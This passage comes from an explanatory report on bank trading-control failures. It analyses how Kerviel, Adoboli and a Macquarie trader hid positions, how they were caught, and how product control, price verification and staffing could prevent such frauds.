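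Kerviel varied his methods to avoid dealing repeatedly with the same people. Between January and October 2007, one middle-office team raised nine alerts about false trades with missing or placeholder details. During the same period, accounting staff were pursuing discrepancies with ClickOptions, and risk managers were reporting breaches of limits, which they attributed to the familiar problem of wrongly recorded trades. Each team had a minor anomaly and a plausible explanation for it, sometimes supported by one of the seven emails that Kerviel forged.

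The bank's own inspectors found that staff followed procedure, but that is a low standard because the procedures did not explicitly require staff to verify a trader's explanation or tell a superior about a large anomaly. A bank cannot rely on junior employees to do more than their job requires every time it matters, even if one might expect an accountant with an unexplained difference of €1.1 billion to tell a manager without being instructed to. Writing the extra step into the procedure is safer. Whoever clears a break should record the outside evidence for doing so, and a cancellation should not count as evidence.

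### How a capital calculation exposed the fraud

At the end of 2007, Kerviel was hiding about €1.47 billion of profit with eight false forwards with ClickOptions. On 2 January 2008 he asked an operations employee to replace ClickOptions with an outside broker as the counterparty, and operations made the change the next day. He supplied forged documents to support the change.

The change took the trades out of the monthly comparison with ClickOptions but exposed them to another check. In its daily reports, the bank assumed that subsidiaries would always pay, so the eight trades had not appeared there. An outside broker could fail to pay, and the bank had no collateral agreement with this one. On 7 January the risk department's daily figures showed an exposure to the broker of €2.3 billion on the bank's measure, so high that staff suspected an error.

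At first, events followed the same pattern as in 2007. An employee in a front-office support team asked Kerviel about the trades on 8 January, and later admitted that she had not understood his explanation. He cancelled the trades the next day and used a false provision to hide the profit they had been concealing. The alert disappeared on 10 January, and the risk department regarded the problem as solved.

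But on 8 January, before the cancellation, the back office had sent the accounting division a file of trades for calculating regulatory capital, the money that a bank must hold against possible losses. When Kerviel cancelled the trades in the front office's system, they remained in the accountants' copy. On 15 January the accountants' calculation showed that these eight trades had added about €3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the adjusted total of its assets and exposures that determines how much capital it needs.

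The accountants kept asking Kerviel to explain what the trades represented, even after learning that he had cancelled them, because they still had to decide how to treat the trades in the calculation. On 16 January a middle-office employee told them that the booking was correct and that his department had received confirmations, which were the forgeries Kerviel had supplied.

At a meeting on 17 January he learned that the missing collateral agreement was causing the trouble, and said that the real counterparty was a different firm. This would have reduced the problem to about €390 million. The accountants asked for a signed contract or another formal document, and the following day he produced another forged message. By then a front-office employee had become suspicious of the size of the trades and the use of a broker as counterparty, and managers met that evening. One of them suggested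 calling the supposed counterparty on Saturday 19 January, and the bank then discovered that the trades were fictitious.

This inquiry differed from the earlier ones because the accountants had a copy of the trades that Kerviel could not alter, and someone finally contacted the counterparty without going through him. The bank was also lucky, because nobody had designed the capital calculation to catch fraud, and a file sent two days later might not have contained the eight trades. A firm can get the same protection without relying on luck by saving a copy of each day's trades where traders can't edit it and comparing it with the next day's copy, so that every cancelled trade shows up as missing.

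### One-sided and late trades at UBS

Adoboli's trading at UBS three years later depended on similar weaknesses. The British and Swiss regulators asked UBS to commission an independent investigation, which identified three ways he concealed his positions. The FSA accepted its principal findings. The regulators' account goes further than the criminal verdict, because the jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position but acquitted him of four counts of false accounting.

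One method was to record futures trades with a counterparty called "internal". The front office's risk system did not require him to name the desk on the other side, and did not automatically create the matching trade there. A real internal trade moves risk from one desk to another and leaves the bank's total unchanged, but a one-sided entry removes the risk from the bank's reported total. In the running example, the trader could record an internal sale of 1,000 futures and report no position, while no other desk reported buying them. If the system had created the matching trade automatically, another trader would have found an unexpected €50 million position in his figures and asked about it.

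Another method used real trades with outside parties, which were in the futures settlement system but reached the risk system late. If the trader in the example waits until tomorrow to record his purchase in the risk system, today's report will not show the €500,000 loss. He could not do this if the risk system took its entries directly from the exchange.

Adoboli also recorded false trades in exchange-traded funds, some with deferred settlement dates, like many of Kerviel's. The bank's systems had no automatic filter for unusually large trades or for prices far from the market. A trader could also change a price in the risk system without changing it in the system that first captured the deal, so the bank could hold two prices for the same trade. In August 2011 the false trades with deferred settlement dates produced irregularities of half a billion dollars, according to FINMA's *UBS trading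 losses in London* (2012), but nobody investigated them further.

UBS had a control that Société Générale had lacked, a supervisory system that could produce reports of cancelled, amended and late trades for a manager to review and approve. But the FSA found that the reports on exchange-traded funds went to the desk's previous supervisor, who was no longer responsible for it. The reports on futures did not work until 26 August 2011, less than three weeks before the bank discovered the losses. After that date UBS sent them only to the desk's traders, whose corrections the reports were supposed to expose. FINMA also found that UBS had failed to produce an important control report for several months without anyone noticing.

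Operations staff found large differences between records, and from June 2011 the unexplained amounts sometimes exceeded $1 billion. On 8 August the desk's managers learned that late bookings of real futures had caused some of the differences. The supervisor told the Operations Division that he had spoken to Adoboli and that the positions would be booked out that day, but he did not ask how they had arisen.

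On 19 August the supervisor also learned about the one-sided internal futures. Adoboli said he had been too busy to record some new fund trades and had used internal futures to show the correct risk in the meantime. By this account, he had knowingly entered trades that had not taken place. His managers told him in writing that the practice was unacceptable, but they did not properly investigate it. He said he was building the position for a fund provider, and they could have checked this with the provider.

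Poor records also made the loss harder to measure once UBS had found it. The bank announced the unauthorised trading on 15 September 2011 but did not give the figure of $2.3 billion until three days later. UBS (2011) explained that it first had to be certain it understood the positions in its books.

### Deferred dates again at Macquarie

The gap involving deferred dates, exposed in 2008, reappeared at the London branch of the Australian bank Macquarie. Between June 2020 and February 2022, a trader on its metals and bulk commodities desk recorded 426 fictitious trades to hide his losses. Closing his positions cost the bank about $57.8 million. In November 2024 the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined the branch £13 million. The FCA's *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures* names the trader as Travis Klein and says the bank already knew of some of the weaknesses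 he used.

Macquarie received data directly from the exchanges, and its operations staff compared it daily with the trades that traders had entered. This is the right kind of check, but it left out trades with a future clearing date, and no other check covered them. Klein kept moving the dates of his false trades forward so that they were never compared. In July 2020, operations staff noticed that several of his trades had been in the bank's system for days without a matching trade at the exchange. They told a supervisor, but nobody followed it through. By November 2021, at least one employee also knew that Klein was using future dates.

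Each change of date created an amended entry, and Macquarie had a weekly report on cancelled, amended and backdated trades. Until May 2021, the report's summary left out futures that had cleared through an exchange. After that, the underlying data included them, but the bank's rules automatically marked them as explained, on the mistaken assumption that the daily comparison already covered them. The bank caught Klein in February 2022, when he closed a trade and reopened it on the same day, causing a limit breach that showed up in a routine risk report. He admitted the false trades at a meeting the next day.

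Macquarie's figures also suggest that someone outside a busy desk could review its corrections. The weekly report ran to thousands of lines, and the FCA accepted that supervisors could not practically read them all. But a one-line count for each trader would have shown that Klein was responsible for 9,269 of the 13,311 cancelled, amended or backdated entries on his desk between June 2020 and December 2021, or 70%. The rest of the desk made 4,042 such entries over the same period, or about ten per working day, few enough for one person outside the desk to check.

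## Valuing positions independently of the trader

A firm can record every trade accurately and still report a false profit, because someone has to decide what its positions are worth. If a trader has bought bonds and not yet sold them, his reported profit depends on the price assigned to them, called a mark. If he sets the marks himself, he also determines his reported profit and often part of his bonus.

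Suppose a trader overstates the value of a bond position by €5 million, and the firm pays 10% of each desk's profit in bonuses. The overstatement adds €500,000 to the desk's bonuses this year. The firm will discover the missing €5 million when it sells the bonds, but by then it will have paid the bonuses and the trader may have left. Even an honest trader is a poor judge of what his own positions are worth. He probably bought the bonds because he thought they were underpriced, so he will tend to think a low quote is wrong.

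Firms therefore give two jobs to people outside the desk. The first is explaining the desk's profit every day, which product control does. The second is independent price verification, usually done once a month, which means checking the traders' valuations against prices obtained by people outside the desk.

### Explaining the day's profit

Product control starts with the positions the desk held the night before. It works out what they should have earned from price movements and interest, adds the effect of new trades and fees, and compares the total with the profit or loss the desk reported.

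Suppose a desk holds bonds with a face value of €200 million that pay 5% interest a year. Dealers quote bond prices as a percentage of face value, so each point is worth €2 million. If outside prices fall by half a point in a day, the desk should lose €1 million on the bonds and earn about €27,000 in interest, for a loss of €973,000. If it reports a loss of only €200,000, the controller has a €773,000 difference to explain. The desk may have made the money on a new trade, or the trader may not have lowered his mark.

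This check tests the change in value and not the level, so it would miss a trader who marked the bonds 2.5 points too high both yesterday and today, because the reported change would be right. It also assumes the recorded positions are real, so Kerviel's fictitious trades would have explained his small reported profits quite well.

A controller is more likely to spot a problem if the report shows the large amounts behind a small total. One of Kerviel's portfolios ended 2007 with a profit of just under €4 million, although it had lost about €36 million on shares. Société Générale's inspectors traced most of the difference to a single net gain of €39.3 million, made up of a €1.51 billion transfer from his main futures portfolio minus €1.47 billion of losses on fictitious forwards. The €1.51 billion would have been hard to overlook in a report that listed transfers separately.

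It also helps to check whether a trader's stated business could plausibly have produced the year's profit. Kerviel reported €25 million for 2007 from trading with the bank's own money. He was supposed to have earned it by buying rival banks' turbo warrants, which expire if an index crosses a set level, and hedging them with futures. The inspectors later rebuilt these trades one by one. Kerviel and a colleague had traded warrants equivalent to €916 million of futures at an average margin of 0.6%, or €5.5 million. Kerviel's share was about €3 million, so €22 million had come from somewhere else. A rough estimate at the time would have required little more than a list of the trades and an idea of the usual margin, but none of his managers asked for a detailed examination.

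UBS missed a similar signal. According to the FSA, net revenue on Adoboli's desk was $9 million in all of 2010, $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Some growth was to be expected, since the desk had joined a new division and received higher risk limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits. Product control did not ask for a detailed explanation or analyse the size of the positions the desk took during the day.

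### Checking the price itself

Suppose the trader marks the €200 million of bonds at 98, which values them at €196 million. A product controller asks three dealers for a price, and they answer 95, 95.5 and 96. The median, 95.5, gives a value of €191 million. On this evidence the trader has overstated the position, and his profit, by €5 million.

The median is a sensible choice because one careless or friendly quote can't move it far. But the dealers themselves disagree by a full point, so the firm needs a tolerance, which is the difference it will accept without changing the mark. The tolerance and the choice of quotes can matter more than the quotes themselves:

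| Comparison price | Tolerance | Difference from the mark of 98 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the three quotes: 95.5 | 1 point | 2.5 points | The mark fails |
| Median of the three quotes: 95.5 | 3 points | 2.5 points | The mark passes |
| Highest of the three quotes: 96 | 2 points | 2 points | The mark passes |
| Average of the highest quote and a new quote of 98: 97 | 1 point | 1 point | The mark passes |

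In the last row, the trader has persuaded the controller that the two lower quotes are out of date and has suggested another dealer to ask. Each step sounds reasonable, but together they remove the €5 million. To prevent this, the firm should choose its sources and decide how to combine them before anyone looks at the trader's mark. If a controller drops a quote, someone else in finance should approve the reason.

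The firm also has to decide how far to correct a mark that fails. Some firms might move it only to the edge of the tolerance, which in the first row is 96.5. That removes €3 million of the overstatement and leaves €2 million. A trader who knows this rule can keep all his bonds marked a point too high indefinitely, so moving a failed mark all the way to the median is safer.

Marks that are within tolerance can still add up to a large error. If 20 positions of the same size are each marked 0.9 points above their median, they all pass with a tolerance of 1 point, but together they overstate the desk's profit by €36 million (20 × 0.9 × €2 million). If the errors were honest and unrelated, each mark would be about as likely to fall below its median as above it, and the chance of all 20 being too high would be roughly one in a million. Real errors are often related, for instance when a whole market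 falls late in the day and the marks haven't been updated, so the pattern doesn't prove dishonesty. The firm should still ask about it, and can only see it by adding up each trader's differences from the medians, keeping the plus and minus signs.

The valuation also depends on which price the firm uses. If a dealer would buy the bonds at 95 and sell them at 96, the trader could value them at either price or at the midpoint. Switching from the midpoint to 96 adds half a point, or €1 million, even if the market hasn't moved. A firm can defend more than one convention, but the trader shouldn't be able to switch between them when he needs a better result.

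Large differences should go to someone with the authority to overrule the desk. The firm might send any difference above €1 million to the head of product control and any above €5 million to the finance director on the same day, with lower limits for a trader whose marks repeatedly fail verification. The desk can appeal, but the lower price should stay in the accounts unless the appeal succeeds, because otherwise the trader would benefit from delay.

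### When nobody quotes a price

Some assets have no quotes, so the firm has to estimate their value with a model. The trader can then influence the valuation through the model's assumptions instead of the price.

Suppose the bonds in the example have three years left and no dealer will quote a price for them. The firm can value them by discounting their remaining payments at the yield investors require on similar bonds. The bonds are worth 98.0 at a yield of 5.75% and 95.4 at 6.75%, a difference of €5.2 million on €200 million of bonds. A trader who wants 98 then only has to argue that his borrower resembles the safer companies in the comparison, without needing a quote from a friendly dealer.

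Someone outside the desk should therefore approve the model and choose the comparable bonds. They should also write down the range of defensible values, since a single figure doesn't show the uncertainty. If the range runs from 94 to 97, the firm can record a value near the middle and hold back part of any profit until it sells the bonds. When it sells, it should compare the price with its last few valuations. If a desk regularly sells for less than its marks, it has a valuation problem, even if its models look good.

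Collateral demands can be evidence of a position's value even where there is no market. A counterparty that keeps demanding more collateral than the trader's mark implies is giving the firm an outside valuation of the position.

The same problem is now prominent in funds that buy private companies, private loans and property. A manager who charges 1.5% a year on the value of the assets earns an extra €75,000 a year from a €5 million overstatement. Investors who leave the fund at the inflated value also take money from those who stay. In March 2025, the FCA published *Private market valuation practices*, a review of how British firms value such assets. The FCA found good practice in many firms, including the use of outside valuation advisers, but thought some needed more independence in their valuation functions and among the voting members of their valuation committees.

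The FCA also found that firms had generally recognised the conflicts created by fees and pay, but had only partly identified others, such as those created by borrowing against the assets or using the valuations to attract new investors. Many had no defined process for revaluing assets between scheduled valuations after a market shock. An outside adviser may not solve these problems if the investment team hires the adviser, supplies the forecasts and decides when to ask for a valuation, because the adviser then checks little more than the team's calculations.

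### Provisions at Société Générale

A trader can also raise or lower the reported profit without changing the marks, by making a manual entry called an adjustment. Firms need adjustments to correct for known model flaws and booking errors. They are risky because they don't have to correspond to any trade, so no counterparty will dispute them.

Société Générale called these entries provisions. They were normally tens or hundreds of thousands of euros and rarely exceeded €1 million. The nine that the bank's inspectors attributed to Kerviel's fraud ranged from €63 million to €1,486 million. He needed them to be negative because he was hiding profits at the time. The bank checked provisions only at the end of the month, and Kerviel cancelled his before the check. Four of the nine lasted a single day, and he cancelled two others on 31 August 2007.

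The largest entry, which was unsupported, replaced the eight false forwards on 10 January 2008 and kept nearly €1.5 billion out of the trader's results until 18 January.

The inspectors could not match the amounts of six of the nine provisions exactly to Kerviel's hidden earnings on the day. They inferred fraud mainly from the size of the entries, which is reasonable because Kerviel's official earnings for the whole year were about €50 million. The bank could also have caught the entries easily by their size, because a daily list of provisions above €1 million would have contained all nine and very little else. In July 2007 operations staff noticed a negative provision of €4 billion in one of his portfolios, but nobody verified his explanation.

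Only trading assistants were supposed to enter provisions, but the system did not stop traders from doing so. Seven of the provisions above €50 million were entered under the ID number of the middle-office assistant assigned to Kerviel. The assistant did not report to the trading desk, so the bank had formally separated the two duties, but according to the inspectors, he recorded these amounts without obtaining a valid explanation.

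On 31 December 2007 the assistant also sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave a valuation of €1,464,129,513, within about €23 million of the hidden profit the inspectors later calculated. They saw this as a sign that the assistant knew about the earnings. They could not question him because of the criminal investigation, and they left it to the courts to decide whether he had colluded. The control was weak either way, because a separate employee who enters whatever figure the trader requests adds no independence, even if he is honest.

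### Approving one's own results

The bank's rules also required the front office, within two days, to approve each day's valuation and comment on any profit or loss above €500,000. The division's manager could do this or delegate it to the trader concerned.

Asking a trader to confirm his result has some value because he will notice if the system has lost one of his trades, but it is useless as a check on his honesty. A bank that records his confirmation in the same way as an independent check can easily confuse the two. The €500,000 threshold doesn't help much, because a trader who can offset a real loss with a false gain can keep the reported figure below it.

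Kerviel's manager left in January 2007, and his replacement did not start until April. In the meantime, the desk's most senior trader approved most of its monthly results without exercising any real control over them. Kerviel himself approved the March results of his main group of portfolios, including the small profit that hid a loss of about €28 million. By the end of March he had also built a hidden position of about €5.5 billion in futures.

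The new manager did not analyse his traders' earnings in detail either, although the bank had a tool that broke down profits and losses and a database of the day's trades. The inspectors concluded that he would have detected the fraud if he had consulted them regularly. That may slightly overstate what the tools could show, given how well Kerviel's false trades matched his real ones.

### Suspended losses at UBS

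At UBS, product control could suspend part of a desk's profit or loss, temporarily leaving it out of the reported result. It could do this because of a booking error, a trade that had reached one system before another, or a price that arrived late. Suspending an amount can make the daily figure more accurate, for example by excluding the loss that appears when a clerk enters a €10 million purchase as €100 million.

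The trader usually specified the amounts for product control to suspend. During August 2011 Adoboli requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion, about 30 times his desk's revenue in its best quarter. The FSA found that a junior product controller did not adequately challenge the requests or refer them to anyone more senior. Until 18 August, the daily profit report did not show suspensions separately, so managers could not see from it how much the desk had left out.

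A suspension is a claim that the firm's figures are wrong, and the person making the claim should support it. The controller can ask for the exchange's record of a trade that was booked late, or set a deadline for a late price. The firm should also limit the amount and age of suspensions. Beyond those limits, the loss goes back into the result even if the desk has not finished explaining it. With a limit of, say, $10 million for each trader, Adoboli's requests would have reached a senior manager long before they added up to $1.6 billion.

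Referring a problem upwards isn't enough if the trader is still the one who explains it. In July 2011, UBS's month-end check for doubtful amounts in its accounts found an unexplained difference of 209 million Swiss francs on Adoboli's desk, which was still open when the check closed on 11 August. Staff took it to senior people in the business on 19 August and formally asked Adoboli for an explanation on 24 August. A finance committee on operational risk discussed it and concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli supplied the explanation himself, and on 31 August he made the entry that cleared the difference. Operations staff confirmed the next day that the positions were flat. UBS discovered the fraud two weeks later.

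### The valuation group at JPMorgan

Neither of those banks had much trouble finding a market price for index futures. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, by contrast, lost money in 2012 on a large and complex portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. People could honestly disagree about the portfolio's value, and the office had its own valuation control group to check the traders' prices.

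According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's press release *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013), JPMorgan's senior managers learned from internal reviews that the group was "woefully ineffective and insufficiently independent" of the traders. Spreadsheet mistakes caused large valuation errors, and subjective methods made it easier for traders to set prices that suited them. JPMorgan admitted these facts when it settled the case.

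By late April 2012, senior managers at JPMorgan knew that its investment bank valued the same kind of derivatives far more conservatively than its Chief Investment Office did. Using the investment bank's valuations would have added about $750 million to the office's first-quarter losses. The office's counterparties also valued some of its positions at $500 million less than its traders did, and demanded large amounts of collateral as a result. The two figures may overlap, so they should not be added, but both suggest that the traders overvalued their positions. A valuation group could have found the problem by comparing its prices with those of the investment bank and the counterparties.

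The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reached a harsher conclusion, writing in a report quoted by Investment Executive that the office mismarked its book "to hide hundreds of millions of dollars of losses". The subcommittee put the total loss for 2012 at at least $6.2 billion, so most of the damage did not come from false prices. Independent valuation would have revealed the losses earlier, but it would not have stopped the traders from building the position. In its order, the SEC partly blames the valuation group for the bank's failure to detect and report the full extent of its first-quarter losses, which grew to nearly $6 billion over the next few months.

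The people responsible for correcting the valuations also failed to adequately inform the board's audit committee. Senior managers had personally rewritten the office's valuation policies before the bank filed its first-quarter report, and some executives had reservations about signing the internal statements that supported it. Canellos (2013), in *Statement on SEC Enforcement Action Against JPMorgan*, described the committee as "in the dark". He was co-director of enforcement at the SEC, so this is the prosecutor's view, but the bank had admitted the underlying facts. A valuation group needs a direct route to the audit committee that doesn't depend on managers who also have to defend the quarter's results.

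### Using what traders know

Traders often object that they know the prices better than anyone in the finance department, and there is a good deal of truth in this. A trader in an obscure bond may speak to every dealer who handles it, while a product controller emails three of them once a month. Dealers have little reason to quote carefully for someone who will never trade at the price, and some of the quotes may be a week old. If a controller replaces a good mark with a bad one, the firm's accounts become less accurate, and honest traders come to see the process as a nuisance.

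The objection is weaker than it seems in the JPMorgan case, because most of the people who disagreed with the traders were other professionals in the same market. The investment bank and the counterparties had ample expertise.

When the trader does know more, the firm can ask for his evidence and leave the decision to product control. In the bond example, he may know that a fund bought €15 million of the same bonds yesterday at 97.5, which is better evidence than three casual quotes. He should give the controller the date, size and price of the trade, and the controller should confirm them with the broker or another outside source. If the trade was genuine and large enough to be meaningful, the controller should raise the comparison price. The controller should collect the outside quotes before seeing the trader's mark, because people who have just heard the number 98 find it easier to believe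 a quote of 97 than one of 95.

Product control should also record these challenges. A trader with good information will sometimes report that his own mark is too high. If all of his last 20 challenges would have raised his profit, he is probably withholding information that would lower it.

If the argument continues, the firm can ask the trader to sell some of the bonds. Suppose he has to sell €10 million of them and the best bid is 95.5. The sale brings in €250,000 less than his mark implied, and he will find it hard to keep claiming that the other €190 million is worth 98. The test isn't perfect, because a small sale may fetch a better price than the whole position would. The buyer must also be an outsider, with no promise that the trader will buy the bonds back.

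## Staffing the control functions and handling moves into trading

A firm can separate all the right duties and still do very little checking, either because it employs too few people to do it or because those people think their job is to help the traders. Every check described so far takes time, and a product controller who spends the morning collecting bond quotes has less time to explain the desk's profit.

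### How much a team can check

Suppose four operations employees each have seven hours a day to investigate breaks, a total of 1,680 minutes. A proper check takes ten minutes, because the employee has to read the entry, find the outside record and sometimes ask the counterparty. On a day with 120 breaks, the team needs 1,200 minutes and has 480 to spare.

The desk then expands and breaks rise to 240 a day, so the team has seven minutes for each. If two of the four employees leave, the other two have only 3.5 minutes per break.

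Nobody can make a third of a phone call, so the employees look for something quicker. The obvious choice is to ask the trader, who knows the trade and answers at once. Suppose this takes two minutes. The team can then clear every break by the end of the day if it checks some properly and accepts the trader's explanation for the rest:

| Employees | Breaks per day | Minutes available per break | Breaks checked properly | Explanations accepted unchecked |
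|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 14 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 | 240 | 7 | 150 | 90 |
| 2 | 240 | 3.5 | 45 | 195 |

In the last row, 45 proper checks take 450 minutes and 195 conversations take 390, which uses up the 840 minutes available. Losing half the team cuts proper checks by 70%, from 150 to 45, because even an unchecked break takes two minutes to close. A manager who looks only at the number of breaks still open in the evening will see zero in all three cases.

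The two remaining employees could instead insist on proper checks, clearing 84 breaks a day and leaving 156 open. After a working week they would have 780 open breaks and an unhappy manager. Accepting explanations causes no such visible problems, and because the explanations are usually true, an employee who accepts them will rarely regret it.

A short-staffed team can still catch a persistent fraud if it chooses for itself which breaks to investigate. If the two employees pick their 45 breaks at random, each break has a 19% chance of a proper check. A trader whose false trades cause ten breaks then has only a 13% chance of escaping a proper check on all ten. But employees seldom choose at random. They tend to investigate the breaks that nobody has explained, so a dishonest trader can avoid a check by having an explanation ready. The team should therefore pick the largest breaks and a random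 sample of the others before anyone speaks to the trader.

### Growth at Société Générale

Kerviel's part of Société Générale grew much faster than the staff who checked it. According to the bank's inspectors, the front office grew from 4 to 23 employees in two years, and transaction volume doubled in twelve months. The range of exchange-traded funds went from 12 to 80 in two years. The middle office was chronically short of staff in 2007 because many people had left. The inspectors found several messages in which the managers discussed these difficulties with their superiors.

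Trades in new products probably add more work for control staff than the same number of extra trades in existing ones. Staff have to learn how each product settles and what its ordinary breaks look like, and until they do, they depend on the trader to tell them. Departures from the control staff have a similar effect, because a replacement doesn't know which explanations the trader has already used.

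Even a day-to-day change of staff can matter. In January 2008, a support employee did not understand Kerviel's explanation of his eight false forwards and handed the problem to a colleague the next day. The colleague asked Kerviel to fix it, then told the risk department that the trades had been corrected, without giving an exact explanation.

After the loss, the bank's board set up a committee of three independent directors, which hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to review the bank's controls. PwC (2008) found a "mismatch" between the resources of the support and control functions and the level of front-office activity. It also thought the middle and back offices lacked senior people and relied heavily on manual processing. PwC worked mainly from the inspectors' findings and did not investigate the fraud itself, so its review is not fully independent confirmation of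 those findings.

The people supervising the traders also had little experience. Kerviel's new manager had worked on structured transactions and had no specific knowledge of trading. The manager's superior knew this but gave him no written instructions before November 2007. Both men were busy with the rapid growth of the business, high staff turnover and the effects of the American mortgage crisis. They also regarded Kerviel's turbo warrants as the activity with the lowest operational risk, so supervising it less closely would have seemed sensible at the time.

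### Whether more staff would have caught Kerviel

More staff alone would probably not have exposed the fraud, because employees already carried out most of the checks the bank required. An extra clerk would have followed the same procedure and asked Kerviel the same question. The bank also produced no list of cancelled trades for extra staff to review.

The 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud were also spread over about a year and a half. If a thorough investigation took one hour, one employee could have investigated all 39 in less than six working days. The bank could not have known which 39 to investigate, but even the two overworked employees in the example, checking 19% of breaks at random, would have had less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing them all. This is a crude estimate, because several teams received the alerts and some alerts had a common cause. It still suggests that Kerviel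 escaped detection mainly because staff did not routinely verify explanations, and less because they had time to verify only a few.

PwC, however, found that manual processing and heavy workloads had made some of the bank's existing controls ineffective. This is compatible with the inspectors' finding that staff rarely broke procedure, since an employee with 3.5 minutes can complete every step on a form without learning whether the trade is real.

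A shortage of staff may also help explain why some checks did not exist. PwC noted that the bank's inspectors had already identified some of the weaknesses Kerviel exploited, but that the bank had been slow to correct them. Designing a new check requires experienced people, whom a short-staffed department can least spare from daily work.

The new checks also need staff. Davies (2008), in *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, reported that the bank would invest more than €100 million over two years to strengthen its controls, and that it needed experts in many support and control positions. By May 2008, PwC considered the bank's progress "mixed". For example, technical problems had delayed the new checks on deposits and margin calls.

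A firm should work out how many control staff it needs from the number of breaks and the time a proper check takes. If a desk wants to double its volume or start trading a new product, the head of operations should first say how many extra breaks the team can handle. The desk can grow to that level, but no further until the firm has hired and trained more people. Traders will complain about lost business, but without enough staff to check the breaks, the firm wouldn't know whether the extra profit was real.

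When a team does run out of time, it should pass its unverified breaks to someone more senior instead of closing them. This happened by chance at Société Générale on 16 January 2008, when an accountant with a heavy workload handed the question of the eight forwards to his manager. That helped to expose the fraud, because the manager decided that evening to hold an urgent meeting the next day.

### Helping traders at UBS

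UBS had a different problem, which more operations staff might not have solved. The FSA found that the Operations Division saw its main role as helping the front office to process trades and clear breaks. It had no specific mandate to control risk, and its staff usually relied on the traders' explanations without questioning them.

The division's management reports were also designed largely to improve efficiency and keep the records tidy, and included no analysis of patterns by desk or trader that might indicate unauthorised trading. Operations staff could flag an item in UBS's supervisory system for a desk's supervisor to review. They appear never to have done so, although the system generated many alerts.

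Adoboli's desk had a reputation for producing many breaks, so junior operations staff expected them and did not investigate or tell their managers. This habit gives the least scrutiny to the desk with the worst records. A desk with an unusual number of breaks is either careless or hiding something, and managers should know about either.

Operations staff can help a trader correct an entry without taking his word for it. Helping is reasonable because most breaks are mistakes, and an uncorrected mistake can delay a payment or give an honest trader the wrong position. Traders would also avoid an operations department that treated each typing error as a possible crime, and might stop reporting their errors to it.

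Managers can easily discourage proper checks by judging clerks on how many breaks they close. Suppose one clerk closes 40 breaks a day on the traders' word, while another closes 25 with outside evidence. A manager who counts all closed breaks will think the first clerk is 60% more productive. Counting only breaks closed with outside evidence would give the first clerk zero and the second 25.

After the loss at Société Générale, UBS's operational risk staff reviewed the bank's own exposure to unauthorised trading. In July 2008 they found weaknesses in the culture of challenge in the support and control functions. In December 2010, nine months before the bank discovered Adoboli's losses, they concluded that communication and training had dealt with these weaknesses. Training clerks to challenge traders won't have much effect if their managers still reward speed.

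### Checkers who want to become traders

Some of UBS's middle-office staff hoped for jobs in the front office. The independent investigation suggested that this may have led them to act in the front office's interests instead of controlling it effectively. It did not examine specific individuals, so ambition is a plausible but unproven cause of the weak checking.

A clerk who wants to join the trading desk next year has an incentive not to challenge the head trader, who will help choose the new recruit. If she asks a counterparty to confirm one of his trades, she may gain a reputation for being difficult. The trade will almost always turn out to be genuine, and she will have annoyed him without finding a problem.

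The firm can reduce this pressure by keeping traders out of decisions on the pay and promotion of the people who check them. It can also bar those people from moving to the desk they check, while letting them apply to other desks, so that a head trader cannot offer a job to the clerk who is questioning him.

A more expensive solution is to create senior, well-paid jobs in the control functions, so that a good checker doesn't have to become a trader to get ahead. Suppose a large bank has 100 teams of four checkers and pays each person an extra €60,000 a year to attract and keep experienced staff, at a total cost of €24 million a year. The extra pay would be worthwhile if it prevented one €4.9 billion loss about every 200 years, even without counting the ordinary mistakes that better staff would catch. Nobody knows how much the extra pay would reduce the risk, but a small reduction would be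 enough.

### Kerviel's assistant

Kerviel's middle-office assistant both entered his trades and made the first checks on them, so it was hard to separate helping Kerviel from checking him. The assistant was in his early twenties, and by 2007 Kerviel ranked 15th among the 143 proprietary traders in his division by the profit he reported. Regardless of the formal reporting lines, the assistant was not well placed to refuse him.

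According to Société Générale's inspectors, the assistant entered almost 15% of Kerviel's fictitious trades. They listed 13 that hid earnings and 102 with placeholders or ClickOptions as the counterparty, many of which reduced the risk visible to the bank. These 115 trades are about 11% of the 1,062 fictitious trades the inspectors identified, so the 15% figure may come from a different way of counting.

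The assistant also made Kerviel's explanations more credible. Other control teams normally took their questions about a trader to his assistant first. In July 2007 the middle office asked the assistant about a discrepancy between the front office's figures and the accounts. He asked Kerviel and passed on the answer unchanged. To the recipient, it looked like an explanation from the operations division, although nobody there had checked it.

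The inspectors suspected that the assistant was colluding with Kerviel. They argued that he could not have arrived at the profit figure in his email of 31 December 2007 without knowing about the fictitious trades. The email is much stronger evidence of collusion than the trades, because an assistant who enters whatever the trader requests will enter false trades along with real ones.

The bank fired the assistant, then aged 23, in May 2008. His lawyer said the reason was "professional misconduct", according to the Los Angeles Times' *French bank fires Kerviel assistant* (2008). The Irish Times' *Kerviel in court over Socgen trading case* describes the assistant's appearance with Kerviel at a hearing in Paris.

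The criminal trial did not decide whether the assistant had colluded. An investigating judge sent Kerviel to trial in August 2009, and the criminal court's judgment, the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris' *Jugement* (2010), names him as the only defendant. The court therefore neither convicted nor acquitted the assistant, who is not on its list of witnesses. The bank's accusation against him is best treated as a suspicion.

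A firm can make such an arrangement safer without deciding who was guilty. It can have one employee enter a trader's bookings and another check them and take questions from other departments. It can also move assistants to a different trader every six months or so. A dishonest trader would then have to deceive or recruit a new assistant each time, and the new assistant might ask about something the old one had stopped noticing. The firm would lose some efficiency while each assistant learned the new trader's business.

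### From operations to trading

Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli had all worked in operations before they became traders:

| Trader | Earlier work | First known concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Leeson | Settlements at the American bank Morgan Stanley, then at Barings from 1989 | July 1992, soon after he arrived in Singapore |
| Kerviel | Middle office at Société Générale from 2000, later as a trading assistant | July 2005, within about a year of becoming a trader |
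| Adoboli | Operations at UBS for about two years after joining as a graduate trainee in 2003 | December 2008, two or three years after moving to the trading desk |

All three therefore moved from operations to trading. Their cases are not evidence about the danger of traders moving into control functions.

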